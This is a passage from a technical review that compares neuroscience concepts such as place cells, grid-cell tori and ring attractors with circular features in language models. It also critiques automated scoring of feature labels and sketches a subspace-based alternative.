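A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires most when an animal's head points in a particular direction. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen et al., 2022) calculates such a cell's tuning curve by grouping directions into 6° bins, counting the neuron's spikes in each bin and dividing by the time the rat spent facing that way. The curve shows how the neuron's average firing rate depends on direction, but not what causes the firing or how the rest of the brain uses it.

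The same measurement works for a network. Bassi and Tomar define the tuning curve τⱼ(v) of feature j as its average activation over all tokens where a quantity has the value v. In both brains and networks, the curve can be misleading if something else varies with the quantity. In Bassi and Tomar's bracket data, for instance, a feature that seems tuned to depth may instead be tuned to a particular character.

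Scores for summarizing tuning curves also carry over, along with their weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues use the mean vector length,

MVL = |Σ fⱼ exp(iαⱼ)| / Σ fⱼ

where fⱼ is the firing rate at angle αⱼ. This treats each rate as an arrow pointing at its angle, adds the arrows and divides by their total length. On the weekday circle, a feature that is active only on Tuesday scores 1, and one with strength 1 + cos(2πd/7) scores 0.5. But a feature that is equally active in January and July, and at no other time, scores 0 on the circle of months, because its two arrows cancel. The score would miss it although it is highly selective.

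In a population code, the combined activity of many units represents a value. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, read a fruit fly's heading from a ring-shaped region of its brain. They divided the ring into 16 segments, treated each segment's activity as the length of an arrow pointing at that segment, added the arrows, and took the direction of the sum. An SAE similarly adds up feature directions weighted by their strengths, Σ zᵢDᵢ. If the features cover a circle, the angle of that sum gives the position on the circle.

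Haiku's ten count features form a population code in this sense, since together they reconstruct the curve. Unlike brain cells, however, the features depend on the method used to find them, because SAEs with different designs divide the same curve into different features. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for sums are more like a population of brain cells, because they are part of the model and switching them off changes its answers.

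### Place cells and boundary cells

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Different cells prefer different places, so together they cover the whole area. Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement in Haiku, where different features are active at different positions in a line of text. The features for later positions cover wider ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to the way animals perceive large numbers less precisely than small ones.

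The analogy holds for how these features respond, but not for everything neuroscientists know about place cells. For example, two place cells that fire together in one environment may not do so in another. An equivalent test for Haiku would be whether a feature that peaks at 45 characters in text wrapped at 60 also peaks at 45 in text wrapped at 120. Gurnee and colleagues report that similar features appear in dictionaries of different sizes, but that some split into separate features for different line widths. They don't relate this to place cells, and the split may come from the dictionary rather than from Haiku.

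Bassi and Tomar use the term more loosely. They plot three features as examples of "place-cell tiling" for bracket depth. One is active at depth 0, one rises steadily with depth, and one peaks at the maximum depth. None peaks in the middle of the range, which would be the clearest sign of a preferred place. The first feature also ranks highly for other quantities, and they think it detects the beginning of a structure. They say in their summary that the tiling appears in all three models, although they had no SAE for one of them, Qwen3-4B.

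Boundary cells fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall or another edge. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to Haiku's features for the distance to the end of the line. Different cells respond most strongly at different distances, and so do different features. Unlike a rat, which can see or touch a wall, Haiku has to infer the edge of the text from the lengths of earlier lines. The "boundary heads" that compare the current position with this edge are attention heads, so they correspond to part of the circuit behind a boundary cell, not to the cell itself.

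### Grid cells and the torus

A grid cell fires at many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. *Hexagons all the way down* models an ideal grid cell as the sum of three plane waves. Cells in the same group, called a module, have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in phase. Similar mathematics describes the neurons that language models use for addition, since several of them can follow waves with the same period but different phases.

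Because the pattern repeats, the module returns to the same state when a rat walks far enough in certain directions. Two angles are enough to describe the state, so the possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner and colleagues confirmed this by recording six modules in three rats. They used persistent cohomology, which places a ball around every data point, expands the balls and records how long each hole between them lasts. A torus has one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features when the rats explored an open arena, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

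The shape of the cells' activity can't simply come from the arena floor, because the floor isn't a torus. In bats, the two angles of head orientation do form a torus, and so does the activity of the neurons that represent them. The weekday circle is like the bat example because the week itself is a cycle.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a torus alone doesn't show what mechanism produces it. It could come from neurons that hold one another's activity in place, or from a feedforward network, in which signals pass in one direction. They argue for the first explanation because the toroidal structure largely persisted when the rats' circumstances changed. On a wheel-shaped track, the cells' preferred positions on the torus were on average 31.5° from their positions in the open arena, compared with 135.8° when the cells were shuffled. The torus also persisted in five of the six modules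 during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rats had little information about their surroundings.

However, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, conclude from real data and a simple model that rhythms in neural activity play a key role in making the torus appear. In the simulations in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, networks with different geometries produced individual cells whose maps had similar spacing and regularity.

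The number helix in GPT-J also combines several periodic codes, but a single number determines the angle on all its circles. As the number increases, the angles on any two circles trace a path over a torus without covering its surface. The helix therefore isn't evidence of a similar torus, because a full torus requires two angles that can vary independently.

Persistent cohomology could be useful for studying language models, but it wouldn't settle whether the weekday circle is continuous. If balls grow around seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch when their radius reaches 0.43, leaving a hole in the middle that closes only at a radius of 1. The method would detect a lasting circular hole even though there is nothing between the days. The gaps would show up only in how long the seven points stay separate as the balls grow.

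### What a ring attractor does in a fly

To call a group of neurons a "ring attractor" is to claim that their connections return activity to a ring-shaped set of states after a disturbance, and that no position on the ring is more stable than any other. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) express this as a rule that the network reverses shifts away from the ring but keeps shifts along it.

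Kim and colleagues tested these claims in fruit flies held in place while they flew in a virtual arena. A single bump of activity among E-PG neurons followed the fly's heading and persisted in darkness. The researchers then used light to activate a different part of the ring, and the original bump faded as a new one formed there. After they turned the light off, the new bump settled at a natural strength and either stayed where it was for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

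The bump's gradual drift around the ring helped rule out a simpler winner-take-all circuit, in which neurons compete but have no preference for neighbouring positions. In such a circuit, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear somewhere distant. The experiment was less informative about how the fly updates its heading, because the bump seldom followed the fly's turns in darkness. The tether may have deprived the fly of its normal sense of rotation.

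This evidence goes well beyond finding neurons with suitable tuning curves. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), scientists had studied rats' head-direction cells for decades but still had no definitive evidence of where a ring attractor might be in the rat brain. The term "ring attractor" also doesn't specify a wiring diagram. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) found in simulations that the circuits of flies and locusts can both work as ring attractors, although they are wired differently.

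Noorman and colleagues give an equation for a ring of N neurons:

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] φ(hₖ) + c

Here hⱼ is the input to neuron j, which prefers the direction θⱼ, and φ sets negative values to zero. The constant τ sets the speed of the response, and c is an input that all the neurons share. J_E makes neurons with similar preferences excite one another. J_I is negative, so it inhibits the whole ring and leaves only one bump. The term with v, the turning speed, moves the bump around the ring.

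A simpler rule keeps only the position of the state, with r as its distance from the centre and θ as its angle:

r ← r + a(1 − r)

θ ← θ + v

where a is between 0 and 1. If a = 0.5 and something pushes the state out to r = 1.4 and around by 20°, r returns through 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05 toward 1. With v = 0, the angle stays where the push left it.

Replacing the second line with θ ← θ − b sin(7θ), for a small positive b, gives seven discrete attractors. If Monday is at 0°, the state now returns to Monday after a push of 20°. A push of 30° takes it past the halfway point at 25.7°, so it moves on to Tuesday at 51.4°.

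Researchers had expected small networks to behave in this second way, and Noorman and colleagues describe three signs of it. The bump drifts to a few preferred directions when the animal stops turning, fails to follow slow turns, and follows faster turns unevenly. They saw none of these signs in several flies walking in darkness, although the fly's circuit has few preferred directions. Their analysis shows that even a network of six neurons can hold any direction if J_E is exactly 12, 4 or 2.4. With J_E at 6 or 3, the bump drifts to discrete positions. So finding seven features for weekdays would not by itself imply seven stable states.

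### Testing for an attractor in a transformer

In a ring attractor, activations that are pushed off the ring return to it. A circular plot can't establish this because it shows only where activations lie. Word embeddings also arrange the months in a circle, for example, but they are fixed vectors, with no mechanism for returning a displaced point to that circle.

It isn't obvious what should count as time in a transformer. The fly's neurons keep acting on one another through the same connections, whereas each layer of a transformer usually has its own weights. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) describes earlier work that treats the layers of a residual network as a flow,

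x′(t) = y(x(t), θ(t))

where θ(t) now stands for the weights, which change with depth t. Successive layers could still push activations toward a ring, but Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 of them and they don't form a recurrent circuit. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) uses the term "residual attractor" for a direction at which this kind of flow is stable, and limits it to a local approximation near a cluster of similar tokens. A ring attractor would need a closed loop of such directions, with no tendency to move from one to another.

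The table gives the results that each account predicts if researchers push an activation at an early layer and follow it through later ones.

| Push | Ring attractor | Seven discrete attractors | No attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly toward the next day | Stays at the new angle | Returns to the original day | No consistent return |
| Past the halfway point | Stays at the new angle | Moves to the next day | No consistent return |
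| Away from the ring | Returns to the ring | Returns to one of the days | No consistent return |

Such a test needs several controls. The ring may lie in a different plane at each layer, and the preceding text can shift the whole ring, so researchers would need to locate it separately for each layer and context. Activations also tend to grow with depth, which makes a push look smaller relative to the activation even if no layer has corrected it. Researchers could compare the pushes along and away from the ring with equally large pushes in random directions, which would help to distinguish a real return to the ring from this effect.

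Token positions are the other candidate for time. A fly's heading signal persists after the visual cue disappears, but a language model can attend to the word "Monday" from every later token. So a test of persistence would have to block attention to that word, change the angle on an intermediate token and check whether later tokens keep the new angle. Even if they do, the state can't circulate indefinitely unless the model writes it into the text, because information moves only from earlier to later layers within one pass through the model.

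Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, come closest to the layer test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and moved its activations to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations tended to return toward their usual path, but moves at layers 0 and 31 had much more variable effects. Fernando and Guitchounts compare the recovery to a "pseudo-attractor".

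This is evidence of self-correction, but it doesn't involve a ring. A return to one usual path doesn't show that the model could hold any of several alternatives equally well. The replacement activations also kept only two components, which removed most of the original information, and Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes. In their abstract, they attribute the attractor-like behaviour to the lower layers, but recovery was best in the middle of the model and poor at layer 0.

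### Are the seven weekday regions attractors?

The seven regions of low sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues found around the weekday ring resemble discrete attractors. The contrast between these regions and the gaps between them grows from layer to layer, as it would if each layer moved activations closer to the nearest day. Gupta and colleagues describe "discrete states" but don't claim that they are attractors, so this connection is an inference.

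Their measurements also fit other explanations. They show that later activations change more slowly near the days than between them, but not that a displaced activation moves back to a day. A layer that enlarged displacements everywhere, but less near the days, could produce the same contrast.

Llama's activations lie closer to the centre for uncertain sentences than for definite ones. This is hard to reconcile with a ring attractor, which fixes the radius and leaves the angle free, because layers that pulled every activation to the same radius would erase the difference. The weekday evidence suggests instead that the radius varies with certainty and the angle stays close to one of seven values.

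Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list five behaviours of a ring attractor. Its activity responds to the position of a stimulus, persists without one, locks onto one of two competing stimuli, occasionally switches between them, and slides or jumps when a stimulus moves. The weekday ring clearly responds to position, since the day in the text determines the angle. It may also do something like locking onto one stimulus, because most sentences that mention two days produce an activation near only one of them. However, a winner-take-all circuit could do both, and the weekday experiments didn't test whether the activation persists without the original word.

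Researchers can borrow specific tests from neuroscience, such as checking whether a feature keeps its preferred position in a new context or whether an artificially induced state persists. Neuroscience also has examples of a shape suggesting the wrong mechanism. But the borrowed terms can lead readers to assume results that nobody has shown. A ring attractor updates the fly's heading by moving a bump of activity around the ring. Someone who applied the term to Llama's circle of months might therefore expect the model to add months by rotation, but it uses base-10 addition.

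## Why do description scores assume one number per feature?

Researchers who label features automatically usually score the labels automatically too, because an SAE can have millions of features. A language model reads each label and predicts when the feature is active, and the score measures how well its predictions match the feature's actual activity. These methods treat a feature as one number per token. A circle takes up two dimensions, so these methods can only score it one axis at a time, and a label for one axis can get a perfect score without mentioning a circle.

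### From a label to a correlation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the original method, simulation scoring, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to single neurons in GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator:

1. The explainer reads passages in which a neuron was highly active. Each token comes with the neuron's activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The explainer then writes a short label.
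2. The simulator reads the label and some new passages, without the real activations, and predicts a value for every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change the score.

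Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain no strong activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Later work on SAEs kept this mixture. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used five passages of each kind per feature.

OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The lecture summary *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to label, by alternating between labelling a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulator's predictions. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The search could find a better direction,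 but it still produced only one at a time.

Correlation was a cheap substitute for a test of what a neuron does. In ablation scoring, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The score is

1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

where D(simulated) is the average change in the model's output probabilities, and D(average) is the change when the neuron stays at its average value throughout. A label scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged.

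### Yes-or-no tests

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed cheaper scores, including detection and fuzzing, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They point out that an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so a label mainly needs to separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the ones that activate the feature. The paper estimates that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for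 detection.

The results of these tests depend on which inactive passages they include. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random passages seldom contain "stop", so they seldom expose the mistake. The same could happen with a feature that is active only on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. If none of the inactive passages mentions any other day, "days of the week" and a label that names the three days both classify every passage correctly.

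Intervention scoring tests a feature's effect on the model's output. Researchers strengthen the feature while the model writes, and a second model estimates how likely the label is, given the resulting text. The score is

S = average log p(label | altered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so the two scores are high for different features. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which audited the labels from Bills and colleagues, had already called for causal tests. For example, one could swap a neuron's activation between prompts of the form "The year after 2000 is" and check whether the answer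 changes as the label predicts.

### The same feature, a different score

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues reported in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that scores depend more on how researchers run the test than on which SAE they are testing. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They generally treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

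| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Average scores hid much of this instability. Except under fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance.

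A feature that scores differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles may be specific to one of them. That explanation works less well for the Pile and C4, two general text collections that also gave inconsistent scores. The study used a single scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition. It also tested only whether scores are consistent, which is a weaker requirement than capturing what a feature represents.

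A high score may not even require the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Most of the active passages were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and a separate test on simulation scores didn't show that such cues change which features rank highest. Labels do carry information when the cue is removed by cutting passages at random positions. On these passages, one commercial model had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

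### Fourteen tokens on one axis

Even a perfectly stable simulation score would assume that each token has one number per feature, that a higher number means more of whatever the label names, and that researchers choose the axis before anyone writes the label. Detection and fuzzing reduce the number to yes or no, and intervention scoring changes it by a set amount, but all three also work on one axis.

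Scoring the weekday circle one axis at a time can give a correct label a score of zero. For example, we could test the label "days of the week" on fourteen tokens: the seven day names and seven unrelated words. On the circle's first axis, day d has the value cos(2πd/7), with Monday as day 0, and we assume the unrelated words have the value 0. Given the label, a simulator predicts 10 for each day and 0 for everything else. The seven cosines add up to zero, so the correlation between the predictions and the actual values is exactly 0.

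SAE features can't be negative, so a feature along this axis might keep only the positive part, which is 1 on Monday, 0.623 on Tuesday and Sunday, and 0 on the other eleven tokens. "Days of the week" now scores 0.50. The next table compares it with three other labels, assuming the simulator gets the relative strengths right. In the last column, the axis is rotated by 90°, so it measures the sine instead of the cosine.

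| Label | Whole cosine axis | Positive part | Positive part after a 90° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Days of the week" | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| "Monday" | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.14 |
| "Monday, less so Sunday and Tuesday" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Thursday" | −0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The label "Monday, less so Sunday and Tuesday" scores 1.00 on the positive part without mentioning a cycle. It would score just as well if the other four days were scattered at random, as long as they stayed at zero on this axis. After the turn, its score falls to 0.10 and a different label scores best. Since the turn doesn't change the circle, neither label can be the right description of it.

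The positive part also gives Thursday the same activation as an unrelated word, zero, although Thursday is a weekday on the far side of the circle. On the whole axis, Thursday is at −0.90, but that can't mean it is less of a weekday than "the" or "table".

A graded label is better than a bare "Monday". *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) writes graded labels for neurons as weighted sums of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet. It found that a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs, so a label based only on the highest activations misses much of that effect. The best label for the positive part would be 1 × Monday + 0.62 × Tuesday + 0.62 × Sunday, which predicts the activations exactly but still describes only one axis.

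The example also shows how much the choice of passages affects the score. With 63 unrelated words instead of seven, the score for "days of the week" on the positive part rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The feature and label are the same, but the simulator correctly predicts many more easy zeros.

### The case for scoring features one by one

Defenders of the usual scores can argue that when an SAE tiles a circle, each feature is a single number, so it is fair to score each one separately. If seven features each respond to one day of the week, the labels "Monday" to "Sunday" would be correct and should all score close to 1.

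One-dimensional features can hold all the information in a curve, as Gurnee and colleagues argue for Haiku's character count. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) similarly argues that such features are consistent with circular structure. It studies dates and colours using only the features' activations, not their directions, and finds that the order comes from which features are active together.

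The scores, however, don't test the relations between features. Suppose an SAE has one feature per day, and the directions for Tuesday and Thursday swap places on the ring. Each feature is still active on the same day as before, so all seven labels keep their perfect scores, but Monday is now next to Thursday. If the features overlapped, a reader could work out the order of the days from seven labels like "Monday, less so Sunday and Tuesday", but only if they knew which seven of the SAE's thousands of features to combine. The individual scores wouldn't show whether anyone could do this.

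A simulator can score well on every feature and still predict the wrong position. Suppose two perpendicular features represent a point at 45° on a circle, so their strengths are equal. A simulator that predicts one strength correctly and always doubles the other still scores 1 on both, because correlation ignores scale. But its predictions put the point at 63°, an error of 18°. Rescaling each feature separately to run from 0 to 10 can cause the same problem if one has a higher maximum than the other.

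### Scoring a whole subspace

Some researchers already label several dimensions at once. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a model's activations into subspaces and summarizes what each one holds. It labels one 32-dimensional subspace "Position information" and finds two others hard to explain. That label may well be correct, but it doesn't describe how the positions are arranged in the subspace.

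A score for such a description could work as follows. This is a construction from existing methods, not an established procedure:

1. Researchers choose a subspace with perpendicular directions V and record each token's position in it, y = Vᵀx.
2. A language model reads the description and some passages, then predicts a coordinate for each token, such as "Tuesday" or "42 characters".
3. A map fitted on other passages turns each coordinate into a predicted position ŷ.
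4. On new passages, researchers calculate the variance explained, R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖², and, for a ring, the average angle between the real and predicted positions as seen from its centre.

Neither measure depends on how the axes of the subspace are rotated. The description "Monday, less so Sunday and Tuesday" would no longer be enough, because a model that read it couldn't place the other four days.

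Both measures are useful because position on the ring is only part of what varies. Gupta and colleagues measured a scatter of 0.65 ring radii in web text. With that scatter, if the days are equally frequent, even a description that always identified the day could explain only 1 / (1 + 0.65²), or about 70%, of the variance in the ring's plane. Removing the shift that all seven days share would raise the limit to about 95%. A modest R² may therefore be due more to the surrounding text than to a poor description.

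The main weakness is that the fitted map may do the work. Suppose someone wrongly describes the weekdays as lying around a circle in alphabetical order, from Friday to Wednesday. For seven perfectly placed days, the variance explained depends on how much the map can adjust:

| What the map can do | Calendar order | Alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, reflect, resize and shift the circle | 1.00 | 0.22 |
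| Apply any linear map and shift | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Learn a separate position for each day | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the map can fit a separate position for each day, the order of the days doesn't affect the score, and the label "day of the week" alone also scores 1.00. Even the linear map scores a wrong description too highly, since days placed around the circle in a random order would average 0.33. The map should therefore adjust only what is arbitrary, which for a circle means its rotation, reflection, size and position.

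Testing the map on days left out of the fit is stricter than testing it on new passages about the same days. Six days are enough to fit the position and size of a circle with the days in calendar order, and the formula then predicts the seventh day's position. A table of separate positions has no entry for the missing day, and using the average of the other six instead gives an R² of −0.36.

Existing methods cover parts of this procedure, but none starts from a written description. Engels and colleagues used regression to fit chosen functions of the inputs to activations, then looked for patterns in the remaining errors and added functions to explain them. They sometimes used a separate function for each day, which is as flexible as the last row of the table. Modell measures R² on new data for each function his method fits along a curve. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs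 via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) comes closer to comparing descriptions of a whole shape. Researchers specify how far apart the values should be under each hypothesis. For city locations, a sphere fitted better than the alternatives.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic train one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into an activation. Their score is the fraction of variance in the whole activation that the reconstruction explains, which reached 0.6 to 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the method as replacing an SAE's list of feature strengths with ordinary English.

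The second model, which rebuilds the activation, is far less constrained than a rotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation, and they rely on the models' initial training and a penalty to keep the text interpretable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text. A model trained to rebuild the activation from the last 12 tokens instead of a description explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Much of a high score could therefore come from copying the text and letting the second model recompute the activation, although the paper, based on its other evaluations, doesn't consider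 this a major problem at present.

A subspace score would need similar controls, such as running the same map with no description, a shuffled description and a description that gives the wrong shape. The wrong-shape control matters most for familiar concepts, because a language model given only "month of the year" may add a ring of twelve months that the description didn't mention. That ring would be wrong for the step where Llama 3.1 8B adds months.

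Researchers could also extend the ablation score of Bills and colleagues to a subspace. They would replace the actual position y with the predicted position ŷ inside the model, then compare the change in the model's output with the change from replacing y with its average. If both changes are close to zero, the model may not be using the subspace on those passages, even if the description predicts positions in it well.

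## Can a language model notice order or a cycle in a feature's activations?

An automatic label can leave out a cycle because every passage the explainer read came from the same part of the circle, or because the explainer missed the pattern in passages that did show it. Researchers can fix the first problem by choosing different passages, but the second requires a better explainer.

### What the explainer reads

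For each feature, Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 32-token passages. They marked the active tokens in each passage and listed the activation strengths after it. They asked for a short description of what the examples had in common and told the explainer not to list several possibilities. This works well for a feature that responds to sports terms, but less well for order, which shows up in how the examples differ.

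T-Tech's researchers, for example, found an SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B whose average activation peaks about 62 characters into a line. Suppose, for illustration, that its activation at character count c is

10 exp(−(c − 62)² / 200)

The activation is then close to 10 from 60 to 64 characters, 6 at 52 and 72, and 1 at 42 and 82. In the passages with the highest activations, every marked token is 60 to 64 characters into its line. The marked words have nothing else in common, and the explainer has no examples from elsewhere in the line to compare them with.

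Weaker examples would help, but the explainer would still have to find the last newline and count the characters after it. At about four characters per token, 62 characters take up about 15 tokens, so if the marked token comes early in a 32-token passage, the passage won't include the newline. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on features that depend on longer stretches of text and left those for future work.

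They also compared labels based only on the strongest activations with labels based on examples from the whole range. The wider sample usually gave better scores. For a feature related to the word "buffer", it raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95, because the feature also responds to words such as "buff" and "Buffy". But for a feature related to food, it lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.57, because the explainer described prepositions and articles instead of food.

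Listing the activation strengths barely changed the median fuzzing score, which was 0.76 with them and 0.75 without. The explainer may not have used the strengths. But even if it had used them to describe correctly how the activation rises and falls, the score would have improved little, because fuzzing tests only whether the marked tokens are active.

### Labels beside position curves

The closest direct evidence on whether labels capture order comes from T-Tech's study of line breaking, published in February 2026. The researchers selected the SAE features whose average activation varied most with position in the line, then compared each feature's tuning curve with its automatic label.

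Many of the curves were hill-shaped. Feature 126269 in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near 62 characters, and feature 44341 in Gemma-2-9B peaks near 69. The peaks of the 20 features that varied most in each model covered almost the whole line. The labels often sounded plausible but matched the curves only partly, and often missed the features' role in counting. T-Tech's researchers compared the labels and curves qualitatively. They give no count of failed labels and no rule for deciding when a label matches a curve.

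Neuronpedia's labels for two other features show the usual form. GPT-4o mini labelled feature 126579, from the same Llama dictionary, "names referenced in the text". The other feature, from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, has at least three labels. GPT-4o mini labelled it "phrases and words related to explanations or definitions", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave only a square-root sign, and another label describes words that follow an unusual spacing character. Neither feature is among the position features that T-Tech lists, and none of these labels gives a position in a line. A label that matched the curve of feature 126269 would have to give a coordinate, such as "about 62 characters after the last newline".

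The mismatch doesn't show that the explainers were incapable of noticing position, because they may never have been given evidence of it. The examples on Neuronpedia's page for feature 126579 come from 24,576 general prompts of 128 tokens each, and most such text probably has no fixed line width. The labels for the position features may have come from similar prompts.

The curves show averages, so a feature could peak near 62 characters and still depend mostly on which word is there, which would make a label about words partly right. Because T-Tech wrapped all its text at 150 characters, 62 characters from the start of a line is also 88 characters from the limit, and the curves can't show which distance the feature tracks. Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate features for these two distances. Wrapping the same text at 100 characters would help tell them apart. The peak would stay near 62 if the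 feature tracks the distance from the start, and move to about 12 if it tracks the distance to the limit.

Bhalla and colleagues make the stronger claim that someone who inspects the directions of a curve one at a time may not only miss its meaning but "hallucinate a spurious one". They offer this to explain earlier difficulties with automatic labelling, but they did not measure it. T-Tech's plausible but incomplete labels are consistent with the claim, though they leave out position, which is a different mistake from inventing a meaning. To measure how often explainers invent meanings, researchers would need features whose behaviour they already know.

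### Sine waves in a black box

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, took this approach with artificial functions. Their benchmark has more than 2,000 of them, including 1,000 that take a number and return a number. Some of these are straight lines or steps, and others are waves of the form

f(x) = s sin(2π(x − c)/T) + m

where T is the period, c sets the phase, s is the size of the wave and m is an offset. The explainer can't see the formula. It chooses values of x between −128 and 128, receives f(x) for each, and can keep testing until it is ready to write a description and a short program g that imitates the function. For numeric functions, the program succeeds if its normalized error is below 0.1:

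E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12% and the two Llama 2 models on 1% or less. GPT-4 was the best agent across the whole benchmark, which also includes functions of words and strings, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The paper's text and tables give no separate success rate for periodic functions.

Even a separate rate would be hard to interpret, because this error is a poor test of whether an explainer detected a cycle. For a wave with s = 5 and m = 20, the program "always return 20" has an error of 12.5/412.5, or 0.03, so it succeeds without containing a wave. If s and m are equally likely to take any value from −30 to 30, the range given in the appendix, a constant would pass for about a quarter of the sine waves. An explainer could also detect the cycle but fail because its period is slightly off.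 If the offset is zero, the true period is 10 and the explainer finds 10.1, the error is about 0.2, because the two waves drift apart toward the ends of the range even if they agree at x = 0.

One of the paper's transcripts illustrates both causes of failure. The function was a smooth step. GPT-4 first tried a few widely spaced inputs, then −110, −100, −50, 50, 100 and 110. If the function had been a wave with a period of 10, its value would have been the same at all six of these points, and GPT-4 would have seen no evidence of a cycle. GPT-4 then tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which was enough to locate the step. The outputs fell from 8.05 at x = 5 to 0.76 at x = 8, but GPT-4 wrongly reported that the drop came between −6 and 0.

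These results come from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and its mistakes are weak evidence of how well current models read a list of numbers. FIND also presents one function at a time, so it can't test whether an explainer recognizes a shape that several features form together.

### Explainers that run their own experiments

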